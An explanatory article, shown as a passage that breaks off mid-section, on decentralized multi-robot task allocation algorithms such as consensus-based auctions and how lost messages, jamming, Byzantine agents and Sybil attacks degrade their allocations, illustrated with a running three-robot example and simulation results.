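# How decentralized task allocation among autonomous agents fails under adversarial conditions

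## The allocation problem and the ways it can go wrong

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which task. Search-and-rescue robots face it when several rooms of a collapsed building need searching at once, and warehouse robots face it with every new batch of orders. *Optimizing Coalition Formation Strategies for Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Arjun, Parlevliet and colleagues, 2025) also lists mines and farms among the places where robot teams already work. Programs that share out computing jobs have the same problem, so researchers often call both robots and programs "agents". Allocation is decentralized when the agents decide without a central planner, using local information and the messages they exchange.

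*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) introduced terms that later authors still use. It defines a task as a subgoal that the team needs for its overall goal and can achieve independently of the other subgoals, such as delivering a package to a room or watching an entrance for intruders. For each task it can perform, a robot estimates the quality of the result and the cost of achieving it, such as battery power, then subtracts the cost from the quality to get its score. A robot offering quality 20 at cost 10 therefore has the same score as one offering quality 15 at cost 5. The number a robot announces to the others is its bid, which may differ from its true score.

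### The problem in symbols

Let sᵢⱼ be agent i's score for task j, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if agent i does task j and 0 if it does not. The team wants the allocation with the highest total score:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task j, and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ L for every agent i.

At most one agent does each task, and no agent does more than L tasks. An allocation can therefore leave a task undone, and the only penalty is the lost score.

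A small example will serve throughout. Three robots, R1, R2 and R3, have three rooms to search, A, B and C, and each robot takes one room, so L = 1. Their scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| R2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| R3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

There are six ways to give each robot a room of its own. The best sends R1 to A, R2 to B and R3 to C, for a total of 10 + 7 + 6 = 23. Swapping R1 and R2 gives 20, and the two worst allocations give 13. R1 and R2 both score highest on A, but R2 should take B because it loses only 1 point by moving there, while R1 would lose 4. R2 cannot work this out from its own row of the table without learning something about R1's.

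When L is above 1, the scores are no longer fixed. A robot already on its way to the room next door can reach B with little extra travel, so its score for B depends on its bundle, the ordered list of tasks it currently claims.

### Kinds of allocation problem

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether robots handle one task at a time or several, whether tasks need one robot or several, and whether the team assigns tasks only for the present or plans a schedule ahead. The running example is the simplest case, with single-task robots, single-robot tasks, and immediate assignment. Economists and operations researchers knew this case as the problem of matching workers to jobs long before roboticists did, and an exact method from 1955 solves it quickly. Gerkey and Matarić's program matched 300 robots to 300 tasks in under a second on a desktop processor of the early 2000s.

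Planning ahead makes the problem much harder. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so every known method that guarantees the best answer can take impractically long on large problems. Tasks that need several robots are just as hard to allocate, because the planner must also choose the groups. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two robots and three tasks. One robot can both push and pull, and has just enough capacity to do the largest task alone. But it has to share that task, because it must also use some of its capacity on a small pulling task that the other robot, which can only push, cannot do. Robots that do several tasks at once are rarer, because most robots can be in only one place at a time. In surveillance, however, one patrolling robot can check for both smoke and open doors on the same round.

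The scheme assumes that tasks are independent, but often they are not. For example, the effort needed to explore a third site depends on which of two others the robot visited first. Korsah, Stentz and Dias later wrote *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* to cover such cases. According to Aziz and colleagues, their scheme distinguishes dependencies within one robot's schedule from those between the schedules of several robots.

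Much of the work on decentralized allocation is limited to robots that do one task at a time and tasks that need only one robot. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms of this kind, in which agents bid for tasks and compare bids with their neighbours until their records match.

### Why teams do without a planner

If one computer can match 300 robots to tasks in under a second, computing speed cannot justify decentralizing. Gerkey and Matarić advised teams of fewer than about 200 robots to share all their scores and run a centralized method. That advice still looks sound where communication is good. Amazon introduced a single AI model, DeepFleet, to coordinate robot movement across its warehouses, and reported a 10% improvement in travel time. *A Survey of Hybrid Energy-Aware and Decentralized Game-Theoretic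 Approaches* (Hamidoğlu, Elghirani and colleagues, 2026) also finds central control well suited to controlled settings with little uncertainty.

Outside such settings the planner becomes a liability because, as Lott and Honary (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, it concentrates communication, computation and authority at one node. An enemy who silences that node leaves the whole team without its planner. In Ukraine, according to the technology site The Decoder, a human operator marks the area to attack, and the drones decide among themselves which of them strikes and when. Drone-to-drone links reduce the risk from jamming, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, though early missions overloaded the networks. The teams with the most reason to decentralize therefore tend to have the least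 reliable links.

Decentralizing can make allocations worse even when nothing breaks. Agents without a view of the whole system tend to make what Arjun and colleagues call locally greedy choices. The greedy rule is to take the highest remaining score, remove that robot and that task, and repeat. In the running example, this picks 10, then 7, then 6, which happens to be the best allocation. But if one robot scores 10 and 9 on two tasks and another scores 9 and 0, the greedy rule gets a total of 10 when 18 was possible. For one-off assignment, Gerkey and Matarić give the worst case as half the best total.

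Agents that share the decision also depend on the shape of their message network. R1, R2 and R3 form a line in which R1 and R3 are out of each other's range, so R2 must pass messages between them. The network diameter is the number of hops on the shortest route between the two agents farthest apart, which here is 2. If messages travel one hop per round, R3 cannot learn R1's score for A before the end of the second round. Real networks also change as robots move, and a link may carry messages in only one direction. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) models networks this way.

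### Kinds of adversity

Adverse conditions can arise without an attacker. A robot can crash, or develop a fault that leaves it able to do only part of its work. If R2 stops, the team loses its labor, R1 and R3 can no longer reach each other, and their records may still show R2 as the owner of room B. A bid that stays on record after it has become invalid or its sender has failed is called a stale bid.

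Radios also lose messages at random. In Lott and Honary's simulations, each broadcast succeeds or fails independently for each receiver, so one robot can receive an announcement that another misses. The sender may not detect that its teammates now hold different information.

An attacker can cause the same gaps deliberately by jamming the channel with noise, and can choose when and where to do it. In the line of three robots, R2 is the obvious target.

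An attacker can also leave the channel open and send false information about the tasks. Kaminsky and colleagues tested this on three robots building a shared map of a scene where two paths led to a victim. Their attacker overwrote one robot's outgoing messages. The finished map then showed an obstacle that did not exist, and a real hazard blended into the wall. A robot that computes its scores from such a map will choose the wrong route even though its arithmetic is correct.

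Selfishness alone need not hurt the team. If room A has a price of 2, B and C are free, and each robot chooses the room that leaves it the most after paying, then R1 takes A (8 after the price), R2 takes B (7, against 6 for A), R3 takes C, and the team still gets its total of 23. Gerkey and Matarić give the general result that a market of selfish robots reaches the best allocation once prices settle so that no two robots want the same task. Selfishness becomes a problem when an agent can gain by misreporting its scores. For robots with conflicting goals, Hamidoğlu and colleagues recommend non-cooperative game theory, which analyzes what each agent would do if it considered only its own gain.

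A saboteur will accept a bad task, or no task, if that hurts the team. Researchers call an agent Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by telling different lies to different neighbours. An attacker may take control of an agent after it has joined the team. Kaminsky and colleagues cite security testers who gained full control of several commercial robots made by Unitree.

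Finally, one attacker can pose as many agents. This Sybil attack, first described for peer-to-peer computer networks, defeats any defence that relies on honest agents being in the majority. It also weakens defences that look for contradictions. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) points out that methods for discarding conflicting measurements were designed to handle faulty sensors, not an adversary who makes several identities submit matching reports.

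### Kinds of failure

Lott and Honary consider an allocation viable if every task has exactly one robot, and stable if it then stops changing. In their simulations, an allocation has stopped changing if it is the same at three checks in a row and stays the same for ten more rounds. An allocation is conflict-free if no two agents claim the same task. This is a weaker requirement than viability because a conflict-free allocation can leave a task unassigned.

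A duplicated task violates the weaker demand. If R1 and R2 both go to A, nobody searches B because the team has no spare robot. A larger team might only waste some travel. Duplication can also happen later, while the robots are working. If the report that a task is complete gets lost, other robots keep the task on their lists and visit it again.

A task can be neglected even when no task is duplicated. Suppose R2 claims room B and then crashes. R1 and R3 still see an owner for every room, so room B stays unsearched even though no two claims conflict.

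In endless reassignment, agents never settle on an allocation. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (2014) states that agents in one family of auctions can reach agreement only if no agent bids again on an item after being outbid on it. Without that rule, R1 and R2 could keep outbidding each other for A while neither searches. Robot soccer teams met a version of this problem early on. They reassign roles about ten times a second, and players could swap positions too often. One team addressed this by allowing a swap only when both robots stood to gain from it.

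An allocation can pass both tests and still be poor. If R1 goes to B, R2 to A and R3 to C, each room has one robot, but the total is 20. R2 could cause this by bidding 11 for A. It would gain 1 point and reduce the team's total by 3, and nothing in the robots' shared records would reveal the shortfall.

In the last failure, an outsider steers the allocation. Suppose an attacker wants room C left unsearched and invents a robot that bids 20 for it. R3 gives up room C and stands idle, because R1 and R2 outbid it for the other rooms. The recorded allocation is now worth 10 + 7 + 20 = 37, far more than the true optimum, but the team searches only two rooms, worth 17, and leaves room C unsearched as the attacker wanted.

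### How honest robots fail together

These failures can happen even when every honest robot follows its rules. Suppose the three robots follow the advice to share all their scores, and each then computes the best allocation for the whole team and takes its own part. R1's scores never reach R2, and so never reach R3 either. R1 has the full table, finds the allocation worth 23 and goes to A. R2 and R3 know of only two robots, so the best plan they can find sends R2 to A and R3 to C, worth 14, compared with 13 if R2 takes B. R2 therefore goes to A as well. The team searches A twice and never searches B, even though each robot found the exact optimum for the scores it had.

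The fault arises because the program has each robot act on its own records, while the team's purpose is to get every room searched. Whether every room has been searched depends on the building and all three robots together, and no robot can observe it directly.

Agreement among the robots does not guarantee a good outcome. In one of Kaminsky and colleagues' experiments, five honest robots had to settle on a common heading while three hostile ones, each with two extra false identities, took part in the exchange. With no defence in place, the honest robots quickly agreed on the attackers' heading and crashed.

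The same thing can happen with no attacker and no lost message, if the scores leave out something that matters. Gerkey and Matarić describe robots that carry goods and can choose between roads. If each robot ignores the others' traffic, they will all prefer the shortest road, and it will jam. Gerkey and Matarić use the economists' term "externalities" for effects on the team's performance that the scores omit, and warn that these can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". A better auction would not help these robots, because it would still maximise a total that leaves out the effects of traffic.

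## How auctions and consensus assign tasks without a leader

Many methods for dividing work without a planner derive from auctions. Smith (1980) described an early version in *The Contract Net Protocol*, for networked computers that share the parts of a large problem. Each task in that version needs an auctioneer, but in 2009 Choi, Brunet and How showed how a team can hold the auction without one.

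### Auctions with an auctioneer

In Smith's protocol, a computer with a task to hand out becomes that task's manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to a bidder, which becomes the contractor. No computer has a fixed role, so a contractor can split its task and become a manager by announcing the pieces.

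Smith simulated this on a network of sensors that mapped road traffic. The managers were computers with plenty of processing power but no sensors, so they needed signals from their areas. Each sensor bid to the nearest manager it had found, but waited until just before that manager's deadline in case a closer one appeared. The manager then chose a group of bidders with a good spread of positions and sensor types.

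In the running example, suppose R2 manages all three rooms, since it is the only robot in range of both others, and offers them one at a time. For room A, R1 bids 10, R3 bids 4, and R2's own score is 8, so R1 gets the room and stops bidding. R2 then keeps B for itself, with 7 against R3's 5, and R3 takes C. The total score is 23, the highest possible. Offering the rooms in any other order would give the same result, because a different robot scores highest for each room.

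Each robot worked out its own costs and sent one number, so R2 never needed the other robots' maps, positions or battery levels. Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005), in *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, count this among the main strengths of auctions. They also describe how robots recover from a teammate's crash by listening for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each other and auctioning a teammate's tasks again if its signal stops. In their view, the biggest drawbacks were the lack of performance guarantees and of any formal method for designing the scores.

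The auctioneer is a weak point too. Contract Net spreads the job of managing tasks over many computers, but each task still depends on one of them. If R2 crashes after collecting the bids for room A and before announcing the winner, R1 waits for an award that never comes. Smith did not design the protocol for such conditions, and the paper assumes that every computer can reach every other one over a reliable channel. Under that assumption, a late bid does little harm because at worst the manager picks a slightly worse contractor.

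### One task per robot

Choi and colleagues removed the auctioneer by giving every robot its own copy of the auction's results. Their Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm (CBAA) handles the case where each robot takes one task. Every robot keeps a winning-bid list of the highest bid it has seen for each task, with all entries starting at zero. The team works in rounds, each with two phases.

In the auction phase, a robot without a task compares its score for each task with the winning bid on its list. It may bid only on tasks where its score is higher. It chooses the one it scores highest and writes its bid on the list.

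In the consensus phase, each robot sends its list to its neighbours and keeps the largest number it now has for each task:

yᵢⱼ ← max(yᵢⱼ, yₖⱼ for every neighbour k)

where yᵢⱼ is the winning bid for task j on robot i's list. Researchers call this max-consensus. If the largest bid for a robot's own task turns out to be someone else's, the robot gives up the task and bids again in the next round. A fixed rule, such as preferring the lower robot number, settles ties.

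The three robots stand in a line, with R2 in the middle. Their lists develop as follows, with the numbers in the order A, B, C:

| | R1's list | R2's list | R3's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after bidding | 10, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Round 1, after sharing | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 6 | 8, 0, 6 |
| Round 2, after bidding | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 6 | 8, 0, 6 |
| Round 2, after sharing | 10, 7, 6 | 10, 7, 6 | 10, 7, 6 |

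R1 and R2 both bid on A at first. R2 then receives R1's list, which shows a bid of 10 on A against R2's 8, and gives up the room. In round 2, R2 can't beat the bids on A (10 against its 8) or C (6 against its 3), so it bids 7 on B, where its list still shows zero. After the second exchange all three lists match, and the team has the allocation worth 23.

No robot saw the full table of scores. To move to B, R2 needed to know only that some robot had bid 10 for A. For a whole round, R3 wrongly listed R2's withdrawn bid of 8 as the current bid for A, but this did no harm because R3 was not bidding for A.

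Keeping the highest bid is safe here because a CBAA robot gives up a task only to a higher bid. The highest bid for a task therefore always belongs to a robot that still claims it, at least while every robot keeps working.

### Several tasks per robot

The Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA) lets each robot claim a bundle of up to L tasks. Robots bid on single tasks because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Each robot builds its bundle one task at a time, adding the highest-scoring task among those where it can beat the recorded bid.

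The score is now a marginal score, meaning the amount the task adds to the value of the robot's current route. The robot tries the new task at every position in the route and keeps the best:

cᵢⱼ = maxₙ [ S(route with j inserted at position n) − S(route) ]

where S is the value of a route. CBBA keeps the bundle and the route as separate lists. The bundle records the order in which the robot added its tasks, and the route records the order in which it will do them, so the last task added may be the first one done.

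Adding travel times makes the running example a problem of this kind. Suppose each room is worth 12 points, less 1 for every minute before a robot arrives. The rooms lie along a corridor in the order A, B, C, with 4 minutes between neighbouring rooms, and searching a room takes 1 minute. R1 is 2 minutes from A, 6 from B and 10 from C, so its scores are still 10, 6 and 2. R2 is 4, 5 and 9 minutes from A, B and C, and R3 is 8, 7 and 6 minutes from them.

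Now let each robot claim two rooms. R1 adds A for 10. If it goes on to B afterwards it arrives after 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 minutes, so B adds 5. Visiting B first would delay A so much that the route would lose 3 points. R1 therefore puts B second and bids 5 for it. The other robots do the same sums, and the opening bundles are:

| | First task added | Second task added |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A, bid 10 | B, bid 5 |
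| R2 | A, bid 8 | B, bid 3 |
| R3 | C, bid 6 | B, bid 1 |

In the first exchange, R2 loses A to R1. It also releases B, because a CBBA robot that loses a task must release every task it added after that one. R2's bid of 3 for B assumed that it would get there from A, after 9 minutes. Without A, it can drive straight to B in 5 minutes, which makes the room worth 7 to it. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) explains that scores computed around a lost task would be too low, so the robot does better to rebuild that part of its bundle. In round 2, R2 bids 7 for B and beats R1's 5. R1 drops B but keeps A, which it added earlier. The robots end up with one room each, for a total of 23.

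Releasing tasks produces stale bids even in normal operation, which doesn't happen in CBAA. After the first exchange, R3's list still shows R2's bid of 3 for room B, which R2 has just withdrawn. If robots always kept the highest bid they had seen, a withdrawn bid would stay on their lists until another robot beat it, and a robot with a score of 2 for room B would never claim it.

CBBA robots therefore share three records: the winning bids, the winners, and time stamps showing how recent their information about each teammate is, whether it came directly or through others. For each task in an incoming message, the receiver copies the sender's record, resets its own to "no winner", or leaves it unchanged.

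When R2 reports that it holds room B with a bid of 7, and R1 has itself recorded as the winner with a bid of 5, R1 changes its record to show R2 as the winner. If R1's record lists R2 as the winner of B but R2's message lists R1, neither robot is claiming the room, so R1 resets the entry and B is open to bids again. Time stamps matter when a message concerns a third robot. If R2 tells R3 about R1's claims, R3 checks whether its own information about R1 is more recent than R2's. Newer information replaces older information even when it carries a lower bid, which is how withdrawn bids are removed from the system. R3 accepts what R2 reports about R2's own claims.

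### What Choi and colleagues proved

The proofs require diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task's score never rises because the robot added other tasks first. In symbols, cᵢⱼ[b] ≥ cᵢⱼ[b′] whenever b′ is the bundle b with more tasks added at the end. Scores that fall with arrival time usually meet this condition, since extra stops delay the robot. In the corridor, R1's score for B falls from 6 to 5 once A is in its bundle.

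Other natural scoring rules break the condition. Suppose R1 scored a room as 12 minus the extra minutes of driving. Room B alone would take 6 minutes and score 6. With A already on the route, B adds only 4 minutes, so its score rises to 8. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) points out that many realistic problems violate the condition, such as those where the value of one robot's task depends on what another robot is doing. The guarantees then no longer hold, and the robots may never settle on an assignment.

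With diminishing marginal gain, a fixed and connected network, and synchronized rounds, Choi and colleagues proved that CBBA reaches a conflict-free allocation on which all robots agree, within

N × D rounds

where D is the network diameter and N is the largest number of assignments the team can make (the number of tasks, or the number of robots times L if that is smaller). They also proved that the result is the one a central computer would get from the greedy rule, if it recomputed the scores after each assignment.

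Both results rest on the same argument. R1's 10 for A is the highest score in the example, and scores can only fall as bundles fill up, so no robot will ever bid more than 10 for A. R1 also added A to its bundle first, so it can't lose an earlier task and have to release A. The bid therefore stands, and every robot receives it within D rounds. The same reasoning then applies to the highest remaining score, R2's 7 for B, and then to R3's 6 for C. Each assignment takes at most D rounds, so the bound for three rooms and a diameter of 2 is six rounds. The example took two.

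CBBA therefore has the same worst case as the greedy rule, which is half the best total. With one task per robot, each greedy choice rules out at most two assignments in the best allocation: the one that gives this task to another robot, and the one that gives this robot another task. If either were worth more than the greedy choice, the rule would have taken it first, so the best total is at most twice the greedy total. The same bound holds for bundles if marginal gains diminish.

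Two robots are enough to reach the limit. Suppose robot A scores 10 on either of two tasks, while robot B scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second. If A wins the tie for the first task, B is left with the second and the team scores 10, instead of the 20 it would have scored if B had won.

Typical results are much better. Johnson and colleagues cite tests in which CBBA reached about 93% of the best total, but the figure depends on the team's goal. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, measured CBBA against the least total distance travelled and found a median of 81–84% of the optimum. The guarantee is also considerably weaker for that goal. In the corridor, the least total driving is 10 minutes, with R1 searching all three rooms while the others stand idle. CBBA's allocation takes 13 minutes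 of driving but gets a robot to every room within 6 minutes, whereas R1 alone would need 12. Which allocation is better depends on whether fuel or time matters more.

The proofs make several assumptions about the team and its network:

- Every message arrives, unaltered, in the round in which the sender sent it.
- All robots begin and end each round together.
- The network connects all the robots and stays the same until they agree.
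- All robots have the same list of tasks, and none joins or leaves.
- Each robot bids its true marginal score, and that score has diminishing marginal gain.
- Each robot follows the rules.

Choi and colleagues themselves relaxed the assumption about the network. *CC-OPI* (2026) notes that their convergence theory allows links to come and go, as long as the links that appear over some fixed period would together connect the team.

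The robots can agree on who goes where even if their maps differ. R1's map may have a wall that R2's lacks, in which case their scores will be wrong in different ways. The half-of-optimum guarantee then applies to the scores they computed, even if those scores don't match the real building. But the robots must receive each other's bids, winners and time stamps accurately, because CBBA compares these values and cannot check them. If R2's bid of 7 reaches R1 as 70, R1 gives up the room as it would for a real 70. If the bid never arrives, both robots keep the room.

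### Alternatives to CBBA

The assumption of synchronized rounds was the first to cause problems on real robots. Johnson and colleagues tried to synchronize robots running CBBA with a common clock. Long rounds left robots idle at the end of each one. If the rounds were too short, some robots missed the exchange, which affected the algorithm in the same way as a constantly changing network. Having each robot wait for all the others also failed, because one dropped link could delay the whole team.

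Their asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each robot build its bundle and exchange records on its own schedule. Each bid carries the time it was made, so the receiver can sort out messages that arrive in the wrong order. The decision rules also specify whether to pass a message on. If R1 holds room A and receives a report that names another winner with a lower bid, it renews the time stamp on its own bid and broadcasts it. Robots don't pass on old or repeated news. In one run with eight agents and 35 tasks, nearly all the traffic came in the first tenth of a second, and the agents stopped sending after 956 messages. Johnson and colleagues took the silence as the sign that the team had reached agreement. Each robot can apply this test by itself, but jamming also silences a network, so a robot could mistake jamming for agreement.

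*A heuristic distributed task allocation method for multivehicle multitask problems* (Zhao, Meng and Chung, 2016) introduces Performance Impact (PI), which replaces the bid with a task's "significance", or how much the task adds to the cost of its holder's route. The robot with the lowest significance for a task wins it. In the corridor, B adds 4 minutes of driving to R1's route, which already reaches A, while R2 would have to drive 5 minutes to reach B, so R1 keeps B. A PI robot that loses a task removes only that task and rescores the rest, whereas a CBBA robot would also release every task it added later. In simulations, PI gave conflict-free allocations and compared very well with CBBA. *Reliable, Distributed Scheduling and Rescheduling for Time-Critical, Multiagent Systems* (Whitbrook, Meng and Chung) notes that PI's advantage shows in problems with tight deadlines, and that it can get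 stuck in allocations that no single small change improves.

A robot that can predict what its teammates will claim has less to negotiate. In the hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm (HIPC), each robot plans for itself and for those teammates whose behaviour it can estimate, then keeps its own part of the plan and announces it. Planning for others on incomplete information sent two robots to room A in the earlier example. HIPC catches such clashes by adding a round of consensus on the resulting plans. *The hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm with imperfect situational awareness* (Johnson, Choi and How, 2014) extended HIPC to teams whose members have different pictures of the situation. Each robot keeps track of its wrong predictions and drops those that are holding up agreement. In the version that Lott and Honary tested, when a teammate repeatedly departs from a robot's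 predictions, the robot stops planning for that teammate but still respects its claims.

DMCHBA, the Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm, uses no bidding. Each robot collects its teammates' positions and solves the whole assignment with the Hungarian method, an exact procedure from 1955 for matching workers to jobs. That method gives each worker one job, so the robot first makes enough copies of every robot to cover all the tasks. With four robots and ten tasks, three copies of each robot make 12 workers, and two dummy tasks bring the number of jobs to 12. Each robot then takes the tasks assigned to its own copies and puts them in a sensible order. The matching treats every task as a separate trip, so it does not account for two rooms being next to each other. Even so, Samiei and Sun (2023), in *Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm for Task Allocation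 of Multi-Agent Systems*, report lower total costs and shorter run times than CBBA over 1,000 simulations. Because the robots send no bids, they have no exchange that would reveal a disagreement, and they agree only if they all start from the same information and use the same rule for ties.

In the decentralized genetic algorithm (DGA), each robot keeps a population of complete plans for the whole team. It combines good plans, makes random changes, repairs any plan that leaves a task out or assigns it twice, and discards the worst. It then follows its own route in the best plan and sends route changes to its teammates. They repair what they receive and keep it if it improves on what they have. Lott and Honary's version holds 30 plans and runs through 25 generations at each update. This takes far more computing than a single matching. With four robots, ten targets and perfect communication,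 the median DGA run used 1.3 seconds of processor time in all, against about 5 milliseconds for DMCHBA. Because the search is random, two robots with identical information can settle on different plans, so they depend on messages to make their plans agree.

### Recent changes to the bundle algorithm

Much of the work since 2025 keeps CBBA's alternation of bidding and consensus and changes one part of the algorithm. Several groups have tried to cut the number of messages. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) has robots broadcast in response to events instead of in every round. Rodriguez and colleagues report that this reduced communication by 52% with equally good allocations.

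Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, go further. Their robots open a consensus round only in four situations:

- The robot has built a new bundle.
- Its score for its main task has changed by more than a set amount.
- It could beat a recorded winner by a clear margin.
- Too much time has passed since the last exchange.

That last interval gets shorter when the robot has just lost many tasks to others and longer when it has lost few. In simulated rescue missions, the robots completed about as many tasks as teams that communicated constantly, often with a tenth of the traffic.

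The saving weakens the guarantees. Aznar and colleagues limit each consensus to a single exchange of messages, so a bid from R1 cannot reach R3 when R2 stands between them. Choi and colleagues' proof allows for up to N × D rounds because information has to pass from robot to robot. A robot at the far end of the team may therefore act on old records until a later event or the timer triggers another exchange.

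Bundle length also matters. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) compares ACBBA, PI and HIPC under a common limit on how many future tasks a robot may hold. A longer bundle lets a robot plan more of its route but commits it further ahead. Lott and Honary tuned the limit for each method by testing values from 2 to 12, half of the time with perfect communication and half with a quarter of the messages lost. The best limit for minimizing total travel was 2 tasks for ACBBA, 5 for PI and 8 for HIPC. ACBBA's rule of releasing every task that follows a lost one in the bundle may explain why short bundles suit it, though HIPC has the same rule and did best with long ones. For minimizing the longest single route, a limit of 2 was best for all three methods.

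*Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) reintroduces a central auctioneer. Each robot calculates the costs of several possible bundles of tasks, using a quick estimate to narrow the choice and a more computationally intensive one for the bundles that remain. A central solver then picks the combination that best covers the tasks without overlap. The robots don't share their internal models, and the team gets a consistent allocation, but the process again depends on one computer.

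In the Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm (GACA), Rodriguez and colleagues have robots bid on short chains of tasks, formed by linking each task to its nearest neighbour. All robots have the same task list, so each can compute the same chains without sending a message. A robot may then claim all or part of an unassigned chain, or take all or part of a chain that another robot holds. Bids measure cost, and when proposals clash, the one with the lowest total cost wins. In the corridor, this would let R1 claim neighbouring rooms in one move instead of contesting them one by one.

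Across 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, GACA's median result was about 97% of the optimum for total distance, well above CBBA's 81–84%, and it typically settled about one round sooner. Every robot in these simulations could communicate directly with every other robot. Rodriguez and colleagues write that they have not yet tested GACA extensively with imperfect communication.

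## Lost, late and jammed messages

If the link between R1 and R2 is cut in the running example, R1 still bids 10 for room A. R2 bids 8 for the same room, never receives the higher bid, and keeps its claim. R3 takes C as before. The team searches A twice and never searches B, so its total is 10 + 6 = 16 instead of 23.

R2 and R3 hold identical winning-bid lists, and R1 has no other robot's list to compare with its own, so nothing triggers a change to any of the lists. The auction has ended normally in each part of the broken network.

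A late message does less harm than a missing one. In the corridor version of the example, a room loses one point for every minute of delay. If R1's bid arrives just as R2 reaches A after 4 minutes, R2 drives on to B and gets there after 8 minutes instead of 5. Room B is then worth 4 points instead of 7, and the team's total is 20.

### The two generals problem

Having robots confirm the messages they receive can't fully solve the problem of lost messages, as a thought experiment from the 1970s shows. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by an enemy, and they win only if they attack together. Their messengers have to cross the valley, where any of them may be captured. The first general proposes a time but doesn't know whether the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived. If the first general then acknowledges the confirmation,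 the same doubt applies to the acknowledgment.

Robots have the same problem whenever two of them must change tasks together. Suppose R1 holds B and R2 holds A, for a team total of 20. Swapping raises the total to 23. But if only R1 moves, both search A and the total falls to 16. If only R2 moves, both search B and the total falls to 13.

If messages can be lost, no finite exchange of them can guarantee that two robots swap tasks together. Suppose one could. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it acts the same way in either case. Since the robots always act together, the receiver must also act the same way with or without that message, which is therefore unnecessary. Repeating this argument eliminates every message, so the robots would have to swap without communicating at all.

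*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds one level, but acting together with certainty requires all of them. Halpern and Moses proved that a group cannot reach common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks. Likewise, R1 and R2 can be sure of avoiding half a swap only if they never swap.

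Allocation is still possible, because most of it doesn't require robots to act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses show that groups can often reach weaker kinds of agreement, such as eventual agreement. The one-task auction, CBAA, needs only this weaker kind. R1 can set off for A without knowing whether R2 has its bid, and R2 will change course when the bid arrives. Until then, both robots are heading for the same room. How much this hurts performance depends on how often messages fail and how long the records stay wrong.

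### Three models of message loss

Lott and Honary measured in simulation how message loss affects six task allocators: CBAA, ACBBA (the asynchronous bundle auction), PI, HIPC, DMCHBA and DGA. Four robots had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid, in 500 random layouts. Each allocator ran on every layout under 25 channel conditions, with one perfect channel and three kinds of loss at eight levels each. Some allocators ran with separate settings for different goals, for a total of 112,500 simulated missions.

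The simplest model is independent loss, where each copy of a message is lost with a fixed probability, between 5% and 70%, regardless of whether the previous copy arrived.

Real interference tends to come in bursts. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this by having each one-way link switch between a good state, in which messages arrive, and a bad state, in which they don't. If p is the overall share of lost messages, Lott and Honary set the chance that a bad link stays bad at 0.8 + 0.2p. At 50% loss that chance is 0.9, so a run of failures lasts ten messages on average, compared with two for independent loss at the same rate.

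In the third model, called Rayleigh fading, message loss depends on distance. The signal weakens with the cube of the distance and also varies at random, as radio signals do when they bounce off surfaces. At the fifth of the eight levels, the formula gives a loss of 5% between robots six cells apart and 77% between robots eighteen cells apart. This pattern may harm allocation the least, since robots close together lose fewer messages and are the most likely to choose the same target.

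### Agreeing on a plan before moving

In one part of the study, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan for each of 100 layouts, with up to 500 rounds of messages per layout. Messages were lost independently of one another. Lott and Honary left out CBAA because its robots hold only one task at a time. The table gives the number of layouts in which the team reached a viable allocation (every target has exactly one robot) and a stable one (it then stopped changing).

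| | Viable / stable, no loss | Viable / stable, 50% loss |
|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ACBBA | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| DGA | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |

ACBBA and PI often found a viable allocation and then lost it. DGA usually failed before finding one. A DGA robot adopts a teammate's plan only after every fragment of it has arrived, so losing one fragment makes the rest useless. At 25% message loss, DGA still found viable allocations for small problems, but none for 25 or 50 targets.

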